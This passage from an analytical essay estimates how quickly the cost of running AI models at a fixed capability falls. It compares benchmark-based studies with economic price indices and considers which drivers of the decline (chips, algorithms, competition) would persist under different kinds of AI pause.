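They suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down. The method probably adds to the effect. When a model first reaches a score, it is the only option, and its developer may have built it for the best possible result with little regard to cost. So almost any later model designed to be cheap to run will look like a large improvement.

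This makes Gundlach's 31x and 1.7x harder to interpret. The highest scores are also the most recent, so the difference could come from their difficulty or from their age. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of more capable models may make greater use of techniques such as distillation. If difficulty explains the difference, the cost of a very capable model's score could keep falling quickly for years into a pause, but if age explains it, the fall would slow down. Roodman and Emberson's finding that the fall slows even when the score stays the same suggests that age is at least part of the explanation.

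New models keep reaching new benchmark scores, and the cost of each score falls steeply at first, which helps keep the average rate of decline high. A training pause would stop new models from adding scores, so the average would gradually fall from 13x a year as existing scores aged, even if everything that lowers costs continued as before.

The effect on any one score depends on how long the pause lasts. The table below uses the $9 question from the earlier example and assumes that a model has only just reached the score when the pause begins. The last column also assumes that the fall in cost slows smoothly from 66% a quarter to 32% over two years and then stays at 32%.

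| Time since the pause began | Cost if the fall stays at 13x a year | Cost if the fall slows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69 cents | 24 cents |
| 2 years | 5.3 cents | 2.6 cents |
| 3 years | 0.41 cents | 0.55 cents |
| 5 years | 0.0024 cents | 0.025 cents |

For the first two years, the newest capability gets cheaper faster than the average rate suggests. After about three years the reverse is true, and after five, answering the question costs ten times as much as it would at a constant 13x. Someone who uses the 13x average to predict the effects of a pause may therefore be too optimistic about a short pause and too pessimistic about a long one.

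Even on the slower path, the cost after five years is about 1/36,000 of its starting level. The fall would have to slow much further for inference to remain a serious expense for anyone who wanted to use the capability. It might slow that much, since the rate in Gundlach's lowest group is 1.7x a year, well below the 4.7x that the table assumes for later years.

### Coding tasks

Coding matters more to the dangers of a pause than chess does, because much of the work in a cyberattack is writing and analysing code. The estimates for coding are also the least certain.

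WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that a model has to solve by writing code, with five rounds for each problem. The lowest cost of reaching a given accuracy on it has halved about every two months, which is a fall of about 64x a year. This estimate uses accuracy thresholds every 5 percentage points from 5% to 85%, so it depends less on the choice of one score than the 900x estimate does.

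For Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the estimated halving time of the cost depends on the regression method. Ordinary regression, which treats the dates as exact and attributes all the scatter to the costs, gives 2.4 months, or a fall of about 31x a year. Treating the costs as exact and attributing all the scatter to the dates gives 1.0 months, or about 3,200x a year. A method that allows for scatter in both gives 1.4 months, or about 365x a year.

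If the points lay close to a line, the three results would be nearly the same. They differ a hundredfold, so the data are too scattered to determine the rate. The Aider record is also shorter than WeirdML's and lacks many small, cheap models that could probably reach the lower scores. Including them would reduce today's lowest prices for those scores, so prices may have fallen faster than the record shows.

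The coding results suggest, but don't establish, that costs have fallen at least as fast for coding as for other subjects. The 64x figure for WeirdML is outside Gundlach's interval for SWE-bench Verified, which is wide enough to include no fall.

### The estimates compared

*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 CatalystNeuro blog post by Benjamin Dichter, gives a broader estimate. Using Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task, Dichter estimated that the price of a given level of performance had fallen to about a thirtieth of what it was a year earlier, and found that the decline was accelerating. The decline can accelerate even if the price of each score falls more slowly as the score ages, as long as the newest scores are getting cheaper faster than earlier ones did when they were new.

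The estimates by Gundlach's team and by Roodman and Emberson deserve the most weight, because they count the cost of completing the test and cover many models or several subjects. Their overall rates range from 5x to 13x a year. At those rates, a capability that only a large company can afford to use widely would cost a hundredth as much in two to three years. The higher estimates mostly describe newly reached scores, short periods or scattered data. They give some reason to expect costs to fall faster at the start of a pause, but they are a weak basis for predicting its later years.

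The last column of the table shows how long a hundredfold fall would take if each rate stayed constant.

| Estimate | Period | Unit | Annual fall factor | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | 2021 to 2024 | Price per token | About 10x | 24 months |
| Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI | 2023 to early 2025 | Price per token | 9x to 900x | 8 to 25 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, overall | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of a whole test | 5x to 10x | 24 to 34 months |
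| Gundlach and colleagues, highest GPQA scores | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of a whole test | 31x | 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest GPQA scores | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of a whole test | 1.7x | 104 months |
| Roodman and Emberson, overall | 2023 to 2026 | Cost of reaching a score | 13x | 22 months |
| Roodman and Emberson, games | 2023 to 2026 | Cost of reaching a score | 7x to 10x | 24 to 28 months |
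| Roodman and Emberson, mathematics | 2023 to 2026 | Cost of reaching a score | 16x to 19x | 19 to 20 months |
| CatalystNeuro | Year to August 2026 | Cost per task | About 30x | 16 months |
| WeirdML | Until the best score reached 85% | Cost per task | About 64x | 13 months |
| Aider Polyglot | Shorter than for WeirdML | Cost of reaching a score | 31x to 3,200x | 7 to 16 months |

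## Why other measures show a slower fall or none

Economists have also built price indices for AI, and these fall far more slowly than the 5x to 13x a year found in the benchmark studies. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price of AI models fell about 40% a year at constant quality, and that individual models got only about 7% cheaper a year. At 40% a year, a hundredfold fall takes nine years, compared with less than two at 13x.

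The gap is partly because the indices track the typical model on sale, while the benchmark studies track the cheapest one. But work on the indices has also raised doubts about benchmark scores and list prices, and those doubts apply to the benchmark studies too.

### One market measured three ways

In the invented market below, Model A is the only model on sale in Year 0. By Year 1, its price has fallen slightly and two competing models have gone on sale.

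| Model | Test score | Price in Year 0 | Price in Year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $10.00 | $9.50 |
| B | 80% | Not yet on sale | $10.00 |
| C | 60% | Not yet on sale | $1.00 |

A matched-model index compares each model's price with the same model's earlier price. Only A has two prices, so the index falls 5%. B is much better than A at almost the same price, and C is as good as A at about a tenth of the price, but neither affects the index until it has a second price.

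A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate what a given level of quality costs at each date. Zhu's regression has the form

ln(price) = *α* + *β* × capability + *δ*ₜ

Here *β* reflects how much price rises with capability, and *δ*ₜ, which the index follows, is the price level in month *t* at constant capability. In the example, two models score 60% in Year 1, and the regression takes the geometric mean of their prices, √(9.50 × 1.00) or $3.08, as the price of that score. The index therefore falls 69%. B's price determines *β*, which is needed to compare models with different scores.

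The threshold method tracks the price of the cheapest model that scores at least 60%. That model is A at $10 in Year 0 and C at $1 in Year 1, so the price falls 90%, or 10x.

All three figures are correct. A customer who stays with A saves 5%, while one who wants the score at the lowest price saves 90%. The hedonic figure lies between them because it weights A and C equally, even though a buyer seeking the lowest price would now ignore A.

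The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in its consumer price index. Zhu points out that after microprocessor makers stopped cutting the prices of existing chips, the official matched-model index understated how fast computing power was getting cheaper.

### Zhu's index

Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages. No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability estimate for each of 782 models. The main results cover January 2025 to July 2026.

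Zhu reports the rates as changes in the natural logarithm of the price. The matched-model indices fell 0.07 a year, and the hedonic index fell 0.51 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. Since *e*^−0.51 is about 0.60, the hedonic index shows prices falling about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%. That is a fall of about 1.7x a year, and only 2.4x even at the top of the interval.

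The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly. The price for a given level of quality fell only because new models were more capable than the old ones and cost about the same.

An earlier version of the paper gave a faster fall, 0.73 a year in logs, because it included August 2026. Zhu took that month's prices from live web pages and all earlier prices from archived ones. The index dropped because the source changed; the median model in both sets kept the same price.

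The index fell in steps. Half of the fall occurred in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the two small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. Models that already had a price barely moved the index in those months. By December 2025 the index was 55% below its January level. It did not fall between January and July 2026, although the interval runs from a 17% fall to a 32% rise.

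Zhu therefore warns against using the rate as a forecast. Starting the calculation one month later, in February 2025, lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43. The rate also depends on the end date. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in Roodman and Bye's example of a 725-fold fall, at about the time Zhu's period ends, so the index probably doesn't reflect its release.

The index also gives every listing equal weight, so a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as a popular one. Zhu could check the effect of this only for 56 models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025. Their prices at constant quality fell about 7x a year with equal weights and about 22x when heavily used models counted for more. The sample is small and probably differs from the wider market, but the result suggests that buyers move towards models that have become cheaper.

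### A second index, and prices by tier

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, built another hedonic index while studying how quickly models lose their value to the companies that made them. Their data also come from OpenRouter and run from February 2024 to October 2026. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can easily switch models. They found that prices at constant quality fell 71% a year, or by a factor of 3.4.

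The prices of models that stayed on sale fell 14% a year if each model counts equally. Weighted by usage, they rose about 11% a year, because the sellers of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised their promotional launch prices once customers had adopted the models. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in only 3.5% of weekly observations.

The average price customers paid per token fell 17% a year. They could have bought the old quality for 71% less, so they mostly chose better models over lower prices.

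Zhang and colleagues probably found a steeper fall than Zhu (71% compared with 40%) mainly because they gave popular models more weight, which also made the fall steeper in a small check by Zhu. Their longer period is a less likely explanation, since Zhu's own estimates for longer periods show slower falls than 40%. An OECD index that Zhu cites, which also covers other kinds of AI model, fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4x a year.

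Some studies do not adjust for quality at all. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) divides 62 launch and milestone prices into three tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, while flagship models showed no usable trend. But Du mostly defined the tiers by price, with anything under 50 cents per million input tokens counting as economy. A new model that offered mid-tier ability for 10 cents would join the economy tier and leave the mid-tier price unchanged. Such figures show what companies charge in each part of the market, but are weak evidence of what a capability costs.

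| What the measure follows | Study | Change per year | Annual fall factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same models, weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues | +11% | None (a rise) |
| The same models, equal weights | Zhu | −7% | 1.1x |
| The same models, equal weights | Zhang and colleagues | −14% | 1.2x |
| Average price paid per token | Zhang and colleagues | −17% | 1.2x |
| Mid-tier list prices | Du | −36% | 1.6x |
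| Constant quality, equal weights | Zhu | −40% | 1.7x |
| Economy-tier list prices | Du | −47% | 1.9x |
| Constant quality, weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues | −71% | 3.4x |

### Prices per token and costs per task

Averaging explains only part of the gap. Zhu also tracked the lowest price of any model above a fixed capability, which is close to the threshold method. That price fell 1.6x a year (0.46 in logs) for models above the median capability of January 2025 and 2.3x a year (0.84 in logs) for models above the 75th percentile, both well below 5x.

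One likely reason is the starting date. Small models were already very cheap in January 2025 (Phi 4 had reached 12 cents in December 2024), so prices for a middling capability had less room to fall. The slower rate is similar to the fall of 1.7x a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for their lowest-scoring group.

Another reason is that Zhu's prices are per token. Jean-Stanislas Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting reached the same score with about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold and the total cost about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. Over those eight months, the cost of reaching that score still fell at a rate of about 5x a year.

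Long answers can also make the price per token overstate progress, as those of reasoning models did in Gundlach's data. The direction of the error depends on which models a study compares, and a study can determine it only by measuring the cost of the finished task.

Zhu tried to measure that cost, but the data do not establish that it fell. Three versions of the calculation gave yearly changes in log cost of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and all the intervals include zero. The token counts are the weak point, because Artificial Analysis measured them once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied each model's count to all earlier months. About two thirds of the observations therefore combine an old price with a later token count.

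The calculation also includes only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the study by Roodman and Emberson. Zhu states that the calculation cannot test their result. The missing models are the ones that brought costs down, so Zhu's failure to find a fall is little evidence against the estimate that costs fall 13x a year.

### Leaked test questions

The benchmark scores themselves give stronger reasons for doubt. Developers train models on internet text, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. A model that has seen the answers scores above its real ability. If Model C in the example owed part of its 60% to leaked questions, the tenfold fall would apply to a model less useful than Model A.

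Zhu looked for signs of leaked questions in the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale. The plan was to compare models from before and after each benchmark's publication, but for seven of the ten, almost every model in the data came later, so the comparison was impossible. Zhu then tested whether models from different years with the same overall capability scored alike on each benchmark. On six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could test, they did not. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

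Zhu then recalculated everything without the six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of the models hardly changed (its correlation with the old ranking was 0.998), but the rate of decline did change. The table shows the result under three ways of handling the error in the capability estimates. Zhu chose the first before seeing the results and expects it to understate the fall.

| Handling of error in capability | Fall per year, all ten benchmarks | Fall per year, without the suspect six |
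|---|---|---|
| Random draws of plausible capabilities | 40% | 29% |
| Statistical correction (regression calibration) | 53% | 30% |
| No allowance for error | 59% | 32% |

The difference is small enough to be chance in the first row, but not in the other two. Without the six benchmarks, the models keep their order but the distances between them change, and in the regression a given step in capability adds only about half as much to a model's price. The same improvement in the models on sale therefore counts for about half as much in the index.

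A threshold study does not use those distances, so the audit does not provide a corrected 13x figure. But it suggests that leaks, or something that looks like them, affect many of the standard tests. A leak that raised a score by a single point could also distort a rate like the 900x, which depended on Phi 4's exact score.

### Small models that do well on tests

Distillation may inflate benchmark scores even when no test questions leak into the training data. Denain notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than the larger models they imitate and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Part of the apparent fall in cost may therefore be an artefact of measuring ability with tests. A small model might match a large one on exam questions and still fail when a task lasts for hours or changes unexpectedly.

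There is probably also a size below which distillation cannot produce a model that carries out a wide range of tasks well on its own. If so, the cost of that ability would fall more slowly once models neared that size, even while the cost of passing an exam kept falling.

Denain considers Epoch AI's own price data from March 2025 weak evidence for similar reasons. The data leave out the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and they are unusually vulnerable to distortion by leaked questions and by developers who aim for high benchmark scores. Even with these caveats, Denain puts the fall at very roughly 5x to 10x a year.

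### Prices below cost

A falling price shows falling costs only if the seller's margin stays about the same. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies and suggested that the curve would be much flatter if it included those losses.

Only a growing subsidy makes inference costs seem to fall faster than they do. If companies always charged half of what inference cost them, prices and costs would fall at the same rate. But suppose they charged twice their costs at the start of a three-year period and half their costs at the end. Prices would then fall by four times the factor that costs did. At 13x a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years, so costs would still have fallen about 550-fold, or roughly 8x a year.

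Open-weight models offer a partial check on how much of the fall comes from shrinking margins, because competition leaves their sellers little room for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated separate rates for the open-weight models that gave the best value. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the cost of these models fell 4.6x a year, compared with 5.3x for open and closed models together. On the mathematics test AIME, it fell 4.7x a year, compared with 11.7x. Changes in margins may therefore explain more of the fall in mathematics than in science, although the intervals overlap. Among all open-weight models, including those that were poor value, the cost on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2x a year, and the interval for that rate includes the possibility of no fall.

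The Wire China reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had each announced several price increases for their AI services. The threshold method ignores such increases, so a promotional price that lasted a month can remain the recorded cost of a capability for years.

### Retries, checking and approval

Benchmarks come with an answer key, but in ordinary work somebody has to check the answer, run the task again if it's wrong, and approve the result before anyone relies on it. Mira, another reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, argued that the cost of a completed and checked task probably falls much more slowly than 13x a year.

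Suppose a task needs $9 of inference and $5 of a person's time to check the result. If inference gets 13x cheaper each year, the total falls from $14 to $5.69 in the first year, a 2.5x drop. In the second year it falls to $5.05, and after that it hardly changes, because nearly all of the remaining cost is the person's time.

How much this limits misuse depends on how the user can check the model's output. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can often run the attack automatically and see whether it works, so checking adds little to the cost. Someone following a model's instructions for a biological experiment has to carry out the experiment to see whether they work. The benchmark rates are therefore a better guide to costs in the first case than in the second.

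### Why the newest models cost more to run

While older capabilities got cheaper, the cost of running the best available model on a test rose 3x to 18x a year from April 2024 to November 2025, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The range is rough because only a few models set a record on each test in that period.

They argue that small gains in top performance take so much extra inference that its lower price doesn't make up for it. The tests stayed the same, so the increase came from larger models and longer reasoning. An early version of o3 on its high setting cost OpenAI about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

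Part of the rise in scores also came from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores overall. The difference was much smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. So, at least in science, the scores available to people with small budgets rose more slowly than the record scores.

Because costs at the frontier are rising, newer capabilities start at a higher price and take longer to become affordable on any given budget. The table shows how much each further year of frontier progress adds to that wait, if costs then fall at a constant rate.

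| Yearly rise in the cost of the best model | Added wait if costs then fall 13x a year | Added wait if costs then fall 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 5 months | 8 months |
| 18x | 14 months | 22 months |

If the cost of the best model rises faster than the cost of an existing capability falls, each year's new capability takes more than a year longer to reach a hobbyist's budget than the previous year's did. The later a pause began, the more the best model would then cost when it started, and the further ordinary users would be from affording it.

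### The measure that fits the question of spread

The right measure for estimating how many people could use a paused capability is the cost of completing a task at a fixed level of capability. A group that wants the capability needs only one model that has it and can choose the cheapest. An average over all models includes expensive ones the group doesn't need, so it understates how quickly the group's costs fall.

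Hedonic indices are better suited to inflation statistics and to estimating what businesses get for their money. Matched-model indices track the prices paid by a customer who never switches models. These indices would become more relevant during a pause that kept new models off the market, because customers would have no new models to switch to.

The threshold studies that count the cost of a whole test come closest to the right measure. For open-ended work, the lower end of their range, about 5x a year, is the safer central guess, because leaked test questions, brittle small models, growing subsidies and the cost of checking would all make the true fall slower than the measured one. A government worried about cyberattacks has less reason to discount the higher figures, because an attacker loses little by discarding a hundred failed attempts, and a cheap model that is unreliable in ordinary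 work may still succeed once.

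## Which causes of the decline would continue during a pause

A pause would stop only some of the causes of falling inference costs. How fast costs fell during a pause would depend on what the rule forbids and on the relative contributions of better chips, algorithmic efficiency and price competition. The decline could be far slower than the 5x to 13x a year recorded recently.

### Splitting the fall into three causes

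Gundlach and colleagues had only prices to work with, so they separated the causes by division.

They estimated competition by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, whose prices should already be close to cost. For the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, dividing the overall fall of 5.3x a year by the open models' 4.6x leaves about 1.15x for competition. On AIME, 11.7 ÷ 4.7 leaves about 2.5x. (The researchers compared open models with closed ones alone, which probably gives competition a somewhat larger share.)

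For hardware, they used an Epoch AI estimate by Robi Rahman that AI chip performance per dollar improves about 30% a year, or 1.3x. They divided the fall in open-weight prices by the hardware gain and attributed the rest to algorithmic efficiency, which came to 3.2x a year on GPQA Diamond and 3.3x on AIME. However, they counted the hardware gain as a 30% fall in cost, which is 1.4x a year. Using 1.3x raises the algorithmic figure to about 3.5x on both tests. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the GPQA figure, which has a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x.

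Hardware contributes about 1.3x a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3x, for a combined 3.9x. The 3x is a remainder, so it includes everything other than chips that made open models cheaper, such as better training data and distillation, as well as any error in the other estimates. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of energy use that found a 3.1x gain from 2023 to 2025 after allowing for hardware. If that gain took two years, it was only about 1.8x a year, which suggests that 3x may be too high.

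### New models and cheaper serving

A training pause would affect only part of the 3x. In an earlier LessWrong post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues divided efficiency gains into those that reduce the number of parameters (weights) a model uses per token and those that reduce the cost of using each parameter.

Distillation, overtraining and better model designs reduce the number of parameters used for each token. So does a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some parts of the model for any one token. These methods usually require training a new model.

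Serving software mostly reduces the cost per parameter. It can store intermediate results instead of recalculating them, or let a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check at once. A company can apply many of these methods to a model it already has. It can also round the weights to fewer digits, which shrinks the model without a new training run, though usually with some loss of quality.

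According to the post, cost per parameter had fallen relatively little among high-quality models, which suggests that most of their efficiency gain came from new models. New models also accounted for all of the fall in Zhu's price index, which is consistent with this.

However, the cost of serving a model may fall without its price falling. Gundlach and colleagues found only one closed model in their data whose price changed after launch. A company that halves the cost of running a model can keep the saving as profit, and perhaps spend it on the next model. During a pause there would be no next model, so companies might compete by cutting the prices of existing models. Zhu's record of nearly flat prices for those models would then understate how far the prices could fall.

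### How far estimates of efficiency disagree

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, compared four estimates of how much less computing a fixed task needs each year.

| What the estimate measures | Annual factor | Weight in Tadepalli's average |
|---|---|---|
| Inference prices of open-weight models, after hardware | 3.2x | 1/2 |
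| Compute to train a language model to a fixed accuracy | 2.7x | 1/6 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy | 2.5x | 1/6 |
| Training gains that do not depend on the size of the run | 1.1x | 1/6 |

Tadepalli gives the inference estimate the most weight because it measures the right thing. The other three estimates also count, because the inference estimate comes from a few open models over a short period, while they each cover about a decade and measure compute directly. The weighted average is about 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. On a logarithmic scale, the highest of the four estimates is more than ten times the lowest.

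The 1.1x figure is the most relevant to a pause. It comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by several of the researchers who studied prices. They retrained old designs and compared them with newer ones at different sizes. The advantage of the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew with the size of the training run. The transformer needed 7.9x less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29x less to reach a higher level.

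According to Tadepalli, the researchers explained a gain of 6,930x between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the other changes multiplied that by only 2.6 over the eleven years. If they are right, much of what looks like steady progress in methods happened because developers kept training larger models, and a pause that froze the size of training runs would end that part of the progress. A secret developer with few chips would also gain less from new methods than the usual estimate of 3x a year suggests. But this evidence concerns training, and inference efficiency may not depend on scale in the same way.

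### The effect of each kind of pause

Each cause of the decline would respond differently to the three kinds of halt.

| Cause | Training pause | Research pause | Deployment ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips | Continues | Continues unless the rule covers chip design | Continues, but helps only lawbreakers to run banned models |
| Serving software | Continues | Known methods spread, but new ones stop | Continues on permitted models, and often works on banned ones |
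| Distillation | Continues if smaller copies are legal | Continues with known methods if smaller copies are legal | Stops legally for capabilities above the limit |
| Extra training of small models | Continues if the run is below any compute limit | As under a training pause, with known methods | The results are illegal to use if they exceed the limit |
| Price competition | Continues until prices approach cost | Continues until prices approach cost | Ends legal sales of banned models |

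A compute cap would restrict extra training of small models more than any other cause of the decline. By the figures Tadepalli cites, cutting a model's running costs tenfold takes ten to a hundred times more training compute. If the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train, the version that costs a tenth as much to run would take between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. A cap of 10²⁵ operations would forbid that version even if it was no more capable than the original, while a cap on capability would allow it. Distillation would be harder to stop with a compute cap because it can take much less compute.

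Price competition can continue under a training pause, but Gundlach and colleagues point out in their post that its effect ends once prices reach the competitive level, whereas innovation could continue for longer. If a seller charges four times its costs, competition can lower the price fourfold at most. Gundlach and colleagues also saw signs in 2025 that the fall in prices across all models was slowing towards the rate for open models.

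The design of the pause would also affect how many companies sold a capability. If companies behind the leader could train up to its level, several would soon offer the same capability and margins would shrink. If nobody could train anything, a company with the only capable model could keep its price high or raise it.

Even if a deployment ban ended all legal sales of a capability, the cost of running it would keep falling for people who kept a copy of the weights. They would still benefit from faster chips and from software written for permitted models, because much of that software works on any model of similar design.

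### What a ban on new models would remove

If new models account for nearly all of the fall in inference costs, a rule that stopped every new model would prevent most of it. Better chips and serving software would still lower costs. If the rule allowed small, efficient models that were no more capable than existing ones, much of the ordinary decline could continue.

The $9 question from the earlier examples shows how large the difference is. The middle row assumes that legal small models keep the full 3x annual gain from algorithmic efficiency, so it is an optimistic case for users and a pessimistic one for a government trying to contain the capability.

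| What continues | Annual fall factor | Cost per question after three years | Cost of a million questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.3x | $4.10 | $4.1 million |
| Hardware and algorithmic efficiency | 3.9x | 15 cents | $152,000 |
| Everything, at Epoch AI's average rate | 13x | 0.4 cents | $4,100 |

The result of a strict ban on new models would fall between the top two rows, since improvements in serving software would add to the hardware gain. Nobody has measured that addition well for the most capable models.

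The exemption for small models would lower costs for hospitals, schools and small companies, and a public that got cheaper AI every year might tolerate a longer pause. But the same models would also give more people access to the paused capability. To get the full benefit of cheap models without any of that spread, a government would have to exempt ordinary uses and keep dangerous abilities out of the small models.

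### Whether research slows when compute stops growing

Even where small models stay legal, the 3x a year would continue only if researchers kept finding better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that compute for experiments is what limits them. They use a standard model of how economies produce ideas:

yearly improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

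*A* is the quality of algorithms, measured by how far they multiply the value of training compute, and *E* is the compute spent on experiments. *λ* sets how much more experiments help, and *β* sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After a while, the growth rates settle into a simple relation:

growth rate of *A* = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × growth rate of *E*

Progress in algorithms therefore depends on continued growth in compute. If compute's growth rate halves, the growth rate of *A* also halves. The paper applies the model to the length of software tasks that AI can complete, using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Under those forecasts, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

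A pause could be a much larger shock than the slowdown they studied. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of compute spending in November 2026 at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. If a pause froze the compute for experiments, the equation implies that progress would continue, but at a falling percentage rate. If algorithms were improving 3x a year when the pause began and *β* were 1, they would be about 6.5x better after five years, compared with 243x at a constant 3x. With *β* at 0.5, they would be about 14x better.

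The assumption that only compute matters is the weak point, and the authors call it contestable. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to test a different part of their model and found that task length rises fairly steadily with training compute when the methods stay the same. That result doesn't show that new methods depend on compute.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers count for about two thirds of the research input and compute for one third. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%. That 45% includes the direct effect of smaller training runs, which doesn't change the cost of an existing capability, so progress in algorithms alone would slow by less than 45%. By the same figures, if compute stopped growing while staff kept growing 1.6x a year, algorithms would still improve about 1.35x a year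 in the long run.

#### Research in small experiments

Barnett's earlier paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives reasons to expect research to continue with little compute. It catalogues 36 methods used to develop Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used in the original publications' experiments. Half of the methods could have been developed under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or with eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter required almost no computation because they were more efficient ways to get mathematically identical results, although testing some of them took many chips.

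"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer using models that were all trained on a single machine with eight chips. Discovering the transformer took little compute, even though its advantage turned out to grow with scale.

The count may exaggerate how freely research could continue. It gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer, and it leaves out failed experiments and later tests on larger models. Among methods that needed significant compute, the amount required rose about 2.5x a year, so a cap could restrict future research even if it would not have restricted past research. If the trend continued to 2028, the median new method would need about 1,000 H100s. However, researchers with less compute would presumably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

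*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress in language models. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite limits on the chips its developer could get. Those limits were far looser than a cap of eight chips, so the example is better evidence about export controls than about a strict pause.

If efficient training methods keep improving, limits on compute will weaken. Barnett thinks those limits would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

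#### Research done by AI

AI systems could replace some of the researchers a pause had stopped, or do more work with the same chips. Tadepalli models when this would produce a self-sustaining acceleration without any growth in compute or human staff. For that to happen, AI must take over a growing share of research tasks quickly enough, and each unit of compute must support more and more AI research work.

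The efficiency condition compares the growth rates of efficiency and research staff on a logarithmic scale. These are about 0.92 and 0.86 a year, a ratio of 1.07. Any ratio above 1 means that doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, which is enough to support the next doubling of effort. The corresponding value for capability is 3.45. In simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an acceleration because the data are too noisy.

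A training pause that froze capability would break the first condition in this model. AI would get cheaper at the research tasks it could already do, but the tasks that only humans could do would limit progress, and growth would eventually fade. Limiting efficiency research would also work. At Tadepalli's central estimate, lowering the returns to efficiency research by about 6% would be enough, although the required reduction could be much larger if efficiency is growing faster than estimated.

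Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments need, while Whitfill and his co-authors leave out the possibility that AI labour could substitute for it. Their forecasts differ largely because of these choices. Tadepalli cites work by Whitfill and Wu which finds that labour can replace compute fairly easily if all research compute is counted, but hardly at all if only experiments at the scale of the largest models are. A training pause would forbid those large experiments, so it would slow research severely in the second case and much less in the first.

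AI research still needs human researchers. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that AI could not yet automate it. A pause would be more likely to slow efficiency research if it began while human researchers were still needed.

### When chips get more expensive

The hardware gain of 1.3x a year is an average, and in 2026 hardware prices rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for AI had jumped, and some kinds of memory cost four to five times as much as a year earlier. Manufacturers raised server prices by more than their own costs had risen. This led some data-centre operators to delay or cancel purchases and made chips even scarcer.

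Prices kept rising in the summer. According to Pan Lingfei of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by about 30% on 1 June, and Amazon raised the price of some reserved capacity by about 20% a month later. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* that Nvidia's biggest customers would pay over 15% more for servers from early 2027 because of memory prices. The shortage may be easing, though. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply towards the end of the year.

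When other causes are lowering costs 13x a year, a 38% rise in chip rents delays the decline by about six weeks. If hardware were the only cause left, the same rise would delay it by about 15 months.

A pause would change the price of chips. Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If a training pause made many such experiments illegal or pointless, companies could use the chips to serve customers instead, and chip rental prices might drop sharply, but only once. Later, chipmakers with fewer orders might invest less in new designs, and the yearly gain could fall below 1.3x.

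### Better use of the same model

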